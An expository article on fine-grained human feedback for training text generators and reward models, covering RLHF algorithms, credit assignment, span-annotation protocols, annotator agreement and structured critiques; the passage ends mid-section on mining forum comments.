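# Fine-grained human feedback on model outputs for training text generators and reward models

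## Learning from human judgments of whole answers and of their parts

Fine-grained human feedback is information that people give about particular parts or faults of a language model's output. An annotator may mark a false sentence, rate an answer separately for accuracy and relevance, correct a wrong figure, or write a note on what went wrong. The more common alternative is *holistic feedback*, which is one judgment on the whole output, such as a rating or a choice between two outputs. Researchers train language models on both kinds. Most methods for fine-grained feedback modify methods built for holistic feedback, so the holistic methods come first here.

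A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software samples one from these probabilities. The *generator*, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is the model whose outputs people judge and whose probabilities training then adjusts.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

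A model trained only to predict internet text will continue a question the way such text tends to continue, which may not be with an answer. The usual first remedy is *supervised fine-tuning*. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers, given the tokens before it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3 with about 13,000 prompts, as the first stage of a procedure that much later work has copied.

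Good demonstrations take skill and time to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to compose one. In the next stage, the generator therefore writes several answers to one prompt and an annotator compares them. Each comparison yields a *preference pair*, two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at once, which is an efficient way to collect pairs because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them.

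A *reward model* turns the pairs into scores. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. To connect scores with choices, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ, the logistic sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. Training looks for the scores under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable. That amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

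loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

The loss for a pair is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the better answer one point above the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so a reward of 2.4 has no meaning by itself. The formula also leaves out the annotator's reasons for the preference.

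### Training the generator against the scores

Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The generator writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the tokens of that answer more probable if the score beat expectations and less probable if it fell short. The loop then repeats over many batches of prompts. Without some restraint the generator would drift towards strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, because the annotators never judged anything like it. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

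maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(generator ‖ starting model)

The prompt is x and the answer is y. The KL divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily to penalize that movement. The penalty also discourages the generator from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

Three algorithms recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games. PPO makes several updates from each batch of samples. It clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one (to between 0.8 and 1.2, say), so that moving the probability further in the same round does not improve the training objective. PPO usually comes with a *value model*, a second network that predicts at every token how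 much reward is still to come. The algorithm compares this prediction with what followed to compute the token's *advantage*, which determines how much the update raises or lowers that token's probability.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. The generator produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the standard form, where each answer has one reward, every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

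Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model and with the reinforcement learning loop as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the penalised objective above has an exact solution, and that one can rearrange the solution to express the reward through the generator's own probabilities: β times the logarithm of the ratio between the generator's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. With that expression in place of the scores, the pairwise loss becomes

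loss = −log σ(β log [p(better) / p₀(better)] − β log [p(worse) / p₀(worse)])

where p is the generator's probability for the whole answer and p₀ the starting model's. Training on preference pairs is then an ordinary classification problem.

### One score for many tokens

Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, and the generator produces this:

The Sun is about 150 million kilometres from the Earth. Light travels at 30,000 kilometres per second, so sunlight takes about 83 minutes to arrive. The Sun is also the largest object in the solar system.

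The first sentence is true. The second is false, because light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second and makes the trip in a little over eight minutes. The last clause is true but irrelevant to the question. An annotator who sees this answer beside a correct one will prefer the correct one, and a well-trained reward model will give this answer a low score, such as −1 if the average answer to the prompt gets 0.

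Now consider the update. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, the change to the generator's parameters is proportional to

(R − b) × [∇ log p(token 1) + ∇ log p(token 2) + … + ∇ log p(last token)]

where R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and each ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the parameters so as to make that token more probable. The factor (R − b) stands outside the sum. Here it equals −1, and it applies to "150 million kilometres" exactly as it applies to "30,000 kilometres per second". The generator becomes less likely to write either. This is the *credit assignment problem*: the reward belongs to the whole answer, and nothing in it identifies the tokens that earned it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as an active research problem for language models.

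GRPO has the same difficulty because it gives the same advantage to every token in an answer. So does DPO, which computes an answer's probability as a product over its tokens and so treats the true sentence in the worse answer like the rest of it. PPO partly avoids the problem by using a value model. An ideal value model would predict a decent reward after the opening sentence and a poor one after "30,000", so the penalty would fall roughly on the error. But the value model has to learn this from the same final scores, and Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, that the quality of such estimates is still disputed.

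A version of this problem arises one stage earlier, when the reward model is trained. The training data record that annotators preferred another answer to this one, but not whether they objected to the stated speed of light, the remark about the size of the Sun or just the length of the second sentence. The reward model can learn the reason only from regularities across many pairs.

Holistic feedback is still useful. The true sentence will also appear in answers that score well, and over enough samples the undeserved penalties and rewards tend to cancel. This requires more data, and the amount probably rises with the length of the output. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. According to the survey, a single piece of mathematical reasoning can run from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and a long task with tools can run to 100,000 or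 more. Much of the recent work tries to infer from outcomes alone which steps mattered. For instance, in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) build better value models by giving a language model privileged information in its prompt.

Researchers can also ask human annotators which part of an answer is wrong. Someone who has read the sunlight answer closely enough to reject it probably knows which figure is wrong. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed this approach for programs that sort documents, well before anyone applied it to today's text generators. They argued that annotators have to find reasons to reach a verdict, so marking those reasons should add only modestly to the work, and that the marks give the learning algorithm a "shortcut" through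 the credit assignment problem.

### Forms of feedback, and the two things "fine-grained" can mean

Researchers can ask for several forms of fine-grained feedback. The table shows an example of each for the sunlight answer, with a row of holistic feedback for contrast.

| Form | Feedback on the sunlight answer | Gives a location? | Gives a type of fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic rating or preference | 2 out of 5; or "worse than the other answer" | No | No |
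| Category rating | Accuracy 1 out of 5, relevance 3, fluency 5 | No | Yes |
| Step label | Distance: correct. Speed: incorrect. Closing clause: neutral | Yes | No |
| Span label | "30,000 kilometres per second": factual error, major. Closing clause: irrelevant, minor | Yes | Yes |
| Edit | "30,000" becomes "300,000"; "83 minutes" becomes "about 8 minutes"; closing clause deleted | Yes | Only by inference |
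| Critique | "The speed of light is ten times too low, which makes the travel time wrong as well." | If the writer gives one | If the writer gives one |

A *span* is a stretch of text, from a single word to several sentences, that an annotator marks by choosing where it begins and ends. A *segment* is a unit, such as a clause, sentence or reasoning step, into which researchers divide an output for training, using a rule that fixes the boundaries in advance. Much of the engineering in this field consists of converting one into the other, so that the model can receive a reward at the end of each segment (a *segment reward*) instead of only at the end of the output.

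Step labels suit answers that proceed by reasoning, and they are commonly 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect. One step in the sunlight answer is hard to label because its division is right, but it uses the wrong speed, 30,000 kilometres per second, and so gives a false answer of 83 minutes. Lambert describes the usual labels as judgments of the step itself, which need not show whether the solution is still on track. On that reading, the division is correct. Other guidelines could count the wrong speed against the step, and a reward model trained on the labels will reproduce whichever convention the annotators followed. Rewards for the quality of the steps are called *process rewards*. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it would be zero here regardless of the steps.

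Edits and critiques contain information that labels lack. The edit supplies the correct speed and produces a *revision*, a new version of the output that addresses the feedback. The critique explains that one mistake caused the other. But the pairwise loss and the reinforcement learning update both need numbers or pairs, so a researcher who collects written comments must either convert them or train a model on the text itself. A critique's usefulness also depends on its writer, who may name the fault and its place or may write only "this seems off". One response is to set rules for the form of critiques.

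The last two columns of the table separate two properties that the term "fine-grained" covers. *Location* is where in the output the feedback applies, and *type* is what kind of fault it concerns. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators recorded type but not location when they also answered yes-or-no questions about each whole output, including whether it made up facts and whether it gave harmful advice. Annotators in the 2007 study of rationales recorded only location, highlighting the phrases in a film review that supported a positive or negative verdict without sorting them into kinds. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combines location and type.

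Knowing the location of a fault helps with credit assignment because it narrows the set of tokens that a penalty should reach. Knowing its type helps with weighing different faults against each other. When an annotator gives the sunlight answer 2 out of 5, the score depends on how that annotator weighed a false figure against an irrelevant remark, and no one can recover that weighting afterwards. With separate judgments for accuracy and relevance, the developer can set the weights. An experiment that compares typed span labels with preference pairs changes both location and type at once, so a better generator does not show which of them helped.

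### Origins

Both properties are older than the current generators. The 2007 study required a classifier to be more confident about a review than about a copy with a highlighted phrase deleted. Machine translation evaluators had long needed to say what was wrong with a sentence, and in 2014 researchers proposed Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which professional translators mark each error span and record its type and severity. By then, other groups were improving translation systems with human corrections, and in 2017 a dialogue system learned from written remarks on its answers. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trace this history in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback for text generation, and observe that the translators' error spans had been used for evaluation but had not yet been fully exploited to improve generators. Meanwhile, comparing whole outputs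 became the standard for language models through work on summarisation in 2019 and 2020 and then by Ouyang and colleagues. In 2022 researchers began to bring back the older forms, with written feedback on model summaries, and a year later with error spans that crowd workers marked in long answers.

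## How annotators mark errors in sentences and phrases

In 2023, Wu and colleagues had crowd workers mark errors in long answers for a dataset called QA-Feedback. Its questions are ambiguous, with more than one defensible answer. One asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when Robert Borden retired and Arthur Meighen succeeded him. A small language model, fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers, answered each question from a few Wikipedia passages. The workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid tasks, saw the question, the passages, the model's answer and a human answer for reference.

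### Three categories of error

Annotators first mark text that should not be in the output. They mark each error as a separate span, keeping it as short as possible and limiting it to one piece of information. They then label the span as irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent. As evidence, they enter the earlier text for a repetition, or the contradicting passage and sentence for an inconsistent fact. When several labels fit, they choose the one that comes first in a fixed order, which starts with irrelevant.

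The worker then looks for information in the passages that the answer should have included, enters the sentence where it appears, and labels it as a missing answer, major background, or minor background. Finally, the worker corrects the model's answer with small local edits.

Wu and colleagues merged the five labels into two categories. The first covers irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which a reader can find without checking the passages. The second covers false or unverifiable statements. A third category, missing information, applies to the whole answer because there is no text to highlight. Spans from the first two categories cannot overlap, and workers check facts only in text they have not already marked under the first.

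Suppose the sunlight answer had ended by calling the Sun the largest object in the galaxy. A worker would mark the remark as irrelevant and would not also mark it as false. This spares the worker a second judgment, but it leaves false statements that are also irrelevant out of the count of factual errors. Of all the highlighted spans, 76% were marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 24% were marked false or unverifiable. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

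Because the task is demanding, the researchers tested candidates first. They reviewed about 70 attempts at a five-question trial, chose 15 workers, and sent them comments on their annotations throughout the work.

### Likes and dislikes, with reasons

In QA-Feedback, annotators can check facts against the passages and use the reference answer to judge what belongs in a response. Many requests to language models have no such standard. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) studies long answers to open-ended queries, such as a request for a restaurant training programme inspired by a customer's review. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries from Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, wrote two answers to each.

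The researchers took their categories from a pilot study in which three annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 100 answers and explained each highlight in a phrase or a sentence. The researchers then grouped these explanations by recurring theme into 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. A reader may like a span because it states a useful fact or flags a pitfall, and dislike one because it is too wordy, feels generic or misrepresents its source, or just because they disagree with it.

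Four new annotators then did the main task:

1. Read the query, imagine what a good answer would contain, and skim the source document.
2. Read both answers and highlight whatever they like or dislike in each.
3. For every highlight, tick as many reasons as apply, and write in any that the list lacks.
4. Tick reasons for liking or disliking each answer as a whole.
5. Choose the better answer and explain the choice, using the tie option very rarely.

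Unlike Wu's workers, these annotators may overlap their spans, and the guidelines encourage this when someone likes the content of a passage but not its style. Annotators decide how much text to highlight by imagining that they are directing another person's attention to the point so that person can check it quickly. The dataset has 277 answers with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones, and an average of 3.8 reasons per span. The highlights total about 115,000 words and average about 80 words each, which is closer to a short paragraph than to a phrase.

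Wu's workers had to find every error of a defined kind, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators mark what struck them. Their guidelines did not say how many spans to mark.

### Error span annotation in machine translation

The largest body of evidence on span marking comes from translation. Much of it uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from 2014. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter protocol that keeps MQM's error spans and severities but drops its categories. Annotators see a whole document with its translation and work through it a passage at a time, highlighting any stretch of characters with a problem. They click to set the severity to minor (awkward style, for example) or major (such as a changed meaning). For omissions, they mark a special "missing" tag. After marking all the errors in a passage, they give it an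 overall score from 0 to 100.

MQM computes the final score from the marked errors instead of asking annotators for one. The usual formula subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. Kocmi and colleagues object that this penalises long passages, and that one mistake can produce several marks when it affects several words. In their English–German data, the annotators' own scores correlated better with an independent set of expert MQM scores than did scores computed from the same annotators' spans, so the spans left out something the annotators knew about the translation.

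### Time and money

Wu and colleagues report that labelling spans and giving preferences each took about six minutes per question, and they paid an average of $1.65 for either task. Writing a full answer takes about 15 minutes. For span labels, a worker annotated and corrected a single answer. For preferences, a worker compared four answers to the same question, which gives six pairs. Span labels therefore cost the same as preferences per question but considerably more per answer.

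CH-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same material. Their full protocol, including the final choice between the answers, took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. Like Zaidan and colleagues, they attribute the small increase to the careful reading that choosing an answer already requires. The increase is still surprisingly small, given that a pair received on average about ten highlights and forty ticked reasons. Marking may have replaced some of the deliberation that a plain comparison needs, or annotators may have ticked the boxes in a hurry, but the average times are not enough to tell which.

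Translation studies suggest that marking errors has a higher cost. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, gave the same professional translators the same texts with and without error marking, and they estimate that comparison alone costs about a third less than MQM. On that estimate, marking adds about half to the cost of a comparison. Part of the added cost comes from assigning errors to categories. In a study by Kocmi and colleagues, the typical annotator needed 34 seconds per passage when marking errors with severities only and 49 seconds with MQM's categories.

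These times depend heavily on how thoroughly annotators look for errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had English–Russian translations annotated again under nearly the same error span protocol as an official 2024 campaign. Their annotators spent a median of 2.46 minutes on a passage, against 34 seconds in the earlier campaign, and found 3.34 errors instead of 0.65. Professional translators with a more detailed protocol spent 6.31 minutes and found 4.66. The groups also differed in qualifications, so the extra time does not explain the whole increase. Still, a reported time per example means little without the number of errors found.

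### Measuring agreement

When annotators label a fixed list of items, researchers usually correct their raw agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On 100 items that all four annotators judged, CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47 for the choice of the better answer, and they call this agreement moderate.

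Kappa does not work for freely drawn spans. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that kappa needs a fixed set of units, whereas annotators may mark different numbers of spans in different places. Researchers usually treat one annotator's spans as predictions of another's instead, and calculate F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the first annotator's marked text that the second also marked, and *recall* is the share of the second annotator's marked text that the first also marked.

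In the sunlight answer, two annotators might notice the same error but mark different spans, one choosing "30,000" (6 characters) and the other "30,000 kilometres per second" (28 characters). The longer span contains all of the shorter one, so precision is 1. Recall is 6/28, or 0.21, and F1 is 0.35. Agreement would be 0 if only identical spans counted as a match, and 1 if a single shared character were enough.

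Published figures vary in the same way. In Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset, annotators highlighted hallucinations (invented content) in language models' answers. *Mycelium* (2026) compared each annotator's spans with everything the other annotators had highlighted. F1 was 0.07 for exact matches, but 0.75 when any span inside a region that someone else had marked counted as a match. The second measure is very lenient, since marking a single character in each region would get full credit. Still, the gap suggests that these annotators often marked the same places but chose different boundaries. For translation, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured agreement between separate rounds of human annotation on public test sets.

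| Material | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions (Wu and colleagues) | Same exact span | Low |
| | Same label for a sub-sentence (irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent) | 83% |
| | Same label for a sentence (false or unverifiable) | 92% |
| | Same verdict on completeness | 85% |
| Long open-ended answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Same exact span and reasons | Negligible |
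| Translations, MQM, 2023 (Almaghout and colleagues) | Shared characters | F1 0.43 |
| | At least one shared character | F1 0.51 |
| Translations, error span annotation, 2025 (Almaghout and colleagues) | At least one shared character | F1 0.45 |
| English–Russian translations (Popov and colleagues) | Overlapping error spans | 59% |

Wu's agreement percentages come from 300 answers that two workers annotated independently, and they include agreement by chance. If those answers resemble the rest of the data, the training labels allow a rough correction. In the training data, 48% of sub-sentences have an error label, so two workers labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time, and 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.6 for completeness and at most about 0.8 for false sentences.

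A kappa of 0.6 or more is good compared with the agreement annotators reach on pairwise comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that their workers agreed more on every kind of fine-grained label than on pairwise preferences, which they attribute to the more concrete definitions. Song and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, to measure how much translators agreed on which of two translations was better. Alpha was about 0.24 when the translators only picked the better translation. When the same translators marked errors in the two translations side by side and the researchers computed the winner from the marks, alpha was 0.25 for Chinese–English and 0.36 for English–German.

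### Missed faults or noise?

CH-Wang and colleagues do not regard the negligible agreement on spans as a defect. They did not ask annotators to mark every fault, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked might still accept someone else's complaint about it. On this reading, the annotators seldom contradict one another, and their varied marks show the range of preferences that a generator should serve. A competing explanation is that the marks depend partly on what each annotator happened to notice that day.

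CH-Wang's annotators did not review one another's marks, but professional translators did in an experiment by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), described in *MQM Re-Annotation*. A second translator received a colleague's finished annotations, without knowing their origin, and could delete, change or add errors. The second translators kept 62% of the marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 67% in English–German, and deleted 25% and 21%. They also added new errors equal to 59% and 55% of the original number. They therefore accepted most of the first translators' marks but found many errors that the first translators had missed, which supports the explanation from omission.

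But reviewers can also accept annotations out of deference. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to one or two random tokens that no translator had marked, and second translators left 13% of these marks in place in one language pair and 25% in the other. One translator left 79%. Most of the disagreement between annotators also remained after reviewers had the chance to add missed errors. Character-level F1, with half credit where severities differed, was between 0.31 and 0.35 for first annotations and between 0.36 and 0.39 when both sets had been reviewed.

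Annotators also disagree with themselves. Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat the same documents after two months. An annotator's marks overlapped with their own earlier ones in only about 30% of cases, and in 8% when the severity and detailed category also had to match. This is even harder to reconcile with the idea of varied preferences, because a translator's taste is unlikely to change that much in two months.

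Annotators' omissions therefore probably explain much of their disagreement, but many of those omissions are haphazard. CH-Wang's reading holds for marks with a reason attached, which are fair evidence that somebody objects to the text, but not for missing marks, which are weak evidence of anything. Translators also work to a firmer standard than readers of open-ended advice, so real differences of taste may be larger in CH-Wang's data than in any of these experiments.

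### From spans to segment labels

Researchers can avoid the problem of boundaries by asking only whether a segment contains a marked error. Consider three annotators who each mark one fault in the second sentence of the sunlight answer:

| Annotator | Marked text | Whole sentence | "Light travels at 30,000 kilometres per second" | "so sunlight takes about 83 minutes to arrive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
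| A | "30,000" | Error | Error | No error |
| B | "30,000 kilometres per second" | Error | Error | No error |
| C | "83 minutes" | Error | No error | Error |

All three annotators agree when the label applies to the whole sentence. This is appropriate for A and B, who found the same mistake but marked different boundaries for it. A and C, however, marked no text in common. C objects to the result and A to the figure behind it, and the shared label hides this difference. If the segments are clauses, A and C disagree about both of them. Sentence labels also don't show how much of a sentence is wrong, since a sentence with one wrong digit gets the same label as one that is false throughout.

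Wu and colleagues converted the marked spans into labels for training their reward models. A segment was labeled as having an error of a given category if any span marked with that category overlapped it, so a span that ran one word past a comma also put an error in the next clause. They discarded irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent spans of fewer than five words, which mostly carried little information or came from very strict workers. When they prepared the labels for false statements, they left out sentences marked only for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, because nobody had checked the facts there. The conversion produced 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without, and 1,600 false or unverifiable sentences and 3,411 others.

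Segments do not resolve disagreement when one annotator marks nothing. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), a study of span annotation in scientific papers, gives the example of a sentence that mentions two language models. Three annotators marked the name of one model as an unsupported claim, and a fourth marked nothing in the sentence. Whoever combines the annotations has to decide whether three votes out of four count as an error, and whether to keep the fourth vote.

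The organisers of Mu-SHROOM used two kinds of label. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), text gets a "hard" label if more than half of the annotators marked it and a "soft" label if at least one did. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a later task in the same series, which combines the annotators' marks into a probability for every character and compares systems' confidence with it. A disputed phrase then has an intermediate probability, which a reward model could also learn to predict.

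### Choosing segments and categories

Annotators can locate an error precisely when they mark small segments, but they agree more easily on large ones. Segments can also be too large to be useful, because a model learns very little from a label that is nearly always "error". If 48% of sub-sentences contain some irrelevance, as in Wu's training data, and these errors occurred independently, then 73% of sentences with two sub-sentences would contain one, as would 93% of paragraphs with four.

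The best segment size also depends on the kind of error. A phrase can be irrelevant by itself, but a reader usually needs a complete statement to decide whether something is false, and an omission has no location in the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore used a different unit for each of their three error categories: sub-sentences (split at commas and semicolons) for faults such as irrelevance, sentences for false statements, and whole answers for omissions. They chose these units after examining where workers agreed. Measuring agreement on a few hundred doubly annotated outputs before fixing the segments is a precaution that takes little effort.

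The translation results support using a short list of error categories. MQM's core version has 36 subcategories, and the full version about 200. When Almaghout and colleagues counted overlapping spans as matches only if annotators gave them the same category, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions, but 0.19 for awkward phrasing, 0.07 for text inappropriate to its context and zero for register. Agreement was generally lower for rare categories, although it reached 0.28 for character-encoding errors, which are rare but require little judgment. Agreement on severity was also limited, with an F1 of 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones.

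Popov and colleagues reduced MQM to ten named categories and "other". They folded terminology errors into mistranslation, partly because annotators could not easily agree on what counts as a term. Wu's team instead collected five detailed labels and merged them later. Merging can remove disagreements over neighbouring categories, and the original labels remain available. An order of precedence also raises consistency, but it hides the second fault in a span that has two. A model uses CH-Wang's 39 reasons to decide what to change when it revises a span, and for that use it matters less whether another annotator would have chosen different reasons.

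### Text that nobody marked

A converter that labels every unmarked segment "no error" is accurate only if annotators marked every error. Kocmi and colleagues tested this by replacing part of some translations with random words. Annotators using the error span protocol marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases, and MQM annotators in 76%. Yet the error span annotators gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original in 86% of cases, so some of them had evidently noticed the damage without marking it.

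Annotators easily overlook ordinary errors. In the study by Song and colleagues, when two translations of the same text contained the same mistake, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it consistently in only 27% of Chinese–English cases and 45% of English–German cases. When they saw the two side by side, they did so in 68% and 79% of cases. In the study by Popov and colleagues, professional translators found 90% of the errors in the official campaign's annotations, but those annotations covered only 21% of the errors the translators found. Review helps somewhat, and even translators who reviewed their own annotations in the study by Riley and colleagues marked 30% to 41% more errors.

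Unmarked text includes text that someone checked and found good, text with faults too slight to mention, and text that nobody examined closely. In Wu's data, the label "no error" is defensible for most unmarked sentences, because the workers were told to find every error and had passed a test. The label would be much less defensible in CH-Wang's data, where annotators could stop whenever they liked. Those annotators could also mark passages they liked, but only 145 of the 1,448 highlights were likes. A developer who needs dependable examples of good text could ask annotators to judge every sentence, which takes longer, or give unmarked segments less weight than marked ones in training.

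## Structured critiques compared with unstructured criticism from crowds

With a span label, an annotator can mark "30,000 kilometres per second" as a factual error, but can't give the right figure or show which other statements depend on the wrong one. A written critique can include both, but an annotator given an empty text box may write only that the answer could be better.

Researchers have dealt with this in two ways. Some pay annotators for *structured critiques*, under rules that might limit each critique to one flaw or require a severity rating. Others gather *unstructured criticism* that people have already written on forums or in conversations with chatbots, and discard what they cannot use. A paid annotator might write that the sunlight answer gives a speed of light ten times too low, which makes the travel time wrong as well. A forum user might reply, "Wrong, it's 300,000. Did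 you even check?" and a chatbot user, "Are you sure? I thought it was eight minutes." All three comments contain a correction, but it is harder to extract from the last two.

### Rules for writing a critique

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, collected critiques of summaries. Each summary answers a question about one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Contractors, whom OpenAI paid by the hour, saw a passage, several questions about it and several model-written answers to each question. They then did the following:

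1. Rate each answer, and rank the answers to the same question.
2. Write a series of critiques of each answer, roughly from the most to the least severe. Each critique should stick to one issue and be as specific as possible.
3. Label each critique minor, medium, major or critical, where each level is meant to be about twice as severe as the one before.
4. Revise the answer to deal with that critique, starting from the previous revision, or mark the answer for a complete rewrite if it is too poor to repair.

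The researchers varied these steps during the project. In some versions, the contractors did not write revisions. In others, they also chose a category for each critique (coverage, accuracy, coherence or other) and highlighted the evidence for it. They highlighted the passage if the answer left out information, and the answer if a statement was inaccurate or confusing.

One passage is a story about a humble king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game, and the revision added "in the video game Minecraft" and changed nothing else. Because each critique covers a single flaw, the texts before and after a revision can differ only in that flaw, which is useful for training.

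The contractors also had to write at least one critique whenever they rated an answer below 7. If they wrote none, the researchers took the answer to be free of flaws. This rule partly solves the problem of unmarked text, since contractors could not give a low rating without explaining it. The training data for these summaries contain 15,277 critiques, 14,323 revisions and 31,279 labels for whether an answer has any flaw. Another 19,194 critiques concern other summaries and answers to questions.

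In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) worked on a larger scale and set fewer rules. The company hired more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries through two vendors. Annotators read two responses to the same request, each from a different model, and wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each. Every comment had to begin by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Annotators could look at both responses before they finished, so that they would not judge minor issues too harshly. They could check facts online but could not use language models. For scientific and programming questions, the vendor required a relevant degree or work experience.

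After filtering, the dataset has feedback on 81,642 responses. The average comment is 438 characters, or roughly 70 words, near the bottom of the 50 to 250 words the instructions specified. Comments on code are longer, averaging 519 characters, probably because annotators can point to concrete faults in code.

The fixed opening amounts to a rating on a five-point scale, which software can parse easily. The rest of the comment has no set form. An annotator may praise the tone, object to two facts and suggest a shorter ending in one paragraph, without having to say where in the response each point applies.

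A third set of rules organises critiques by type of error. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) gave annotators a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, mostly from tests of reasoning. The annotators looked for errors in arithmetic, logic, common sense and truthfulness, among other types, and wrote feedback for each type they found. The guidelines included examples of bad critiques. One, "Missing steps", names the type of error but not where it occurs. Another gives only the right calculation, without justifying the correction.

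The vendor charged $8 per example, about five times what Wu and colleagues paid a crowd worker to label and correct one answer, although a vendor's price covers more than the annotator's wage. The annotators were required to have native English, strong writing skills and at least a high-school degree. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe them as experts, but these requirements suggest expertise in careful writing, not necessarily in the subject.

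The researchers ended up with 1,317 examples. They joined the comments on each answer into a paragraph with words such as "Firstly" and "Besides", which removed most of the structure the annotators had worked with. They also discarded all feedback about redundancy and inconsistency with the context, because they found it unhelpful. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, trained a separate reward model on irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text. A category's usefulness therefore seems to depend on the task.

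### Selecting critiques that are right

A critique can follow the required form and still be wrong. Saunders and colleagues checked their contractors by giving about 5% of the tasks to ten people each and comparing the rankings. For each summary, they also had a contractor judge whether each of 8 to 16 model-written critiques was valid and helpful. This produced 41,724 labels, nearly three times the number of human critiques of the summaries, because judging a critique takes less effort than writing one.

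In HelpSteer3, three to five annotators commented on each response. The researchers kept the comments from the three whose verdicts on helpfulness agreed most. If those three verdicts still differed widely (for example, one "perfectly helpful" and another "slightly helpful"), the researchers dropped the response. They had inspected early data and concluded that an annotator who disagreed with everyone else was usually mistaken.

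This rule could also discard the most careful reader's comment. Suppose four annotators accept the figure of 30,000 kilometres per second and rate the sunlight answer mostly helpful, while a fifth looks it up and rates the answer slightly helpful. The filter removes the fifth comment, which is the only one that mentions the error. Such cases may not be rare. When professional translators reviewed each other's work, they increased the number of marked errors by more than half. Saunders and colleagues likewise found that contractors reported about 50% more flaws when they could consult model-written critiques.

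The filter also compares only the verdicts, so three annotators who all write "partially helpful" may have complained about different things. Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider this an advantage because different people notice different areas for improvement. They gave the comments to other annotators, who edited 14,461 of the responses.

### Comments from forums and story sites

Most of Shepherd's training data came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and from 16 discussion groups on Reddit, such as those for questions to historians and to cooks. Wang, Yu and colleagues treated a post as a question, the comments directly under it as answers and the replies to those comments as critiques. Most replies are not critiques at all, so the researchers selected them in several steps:

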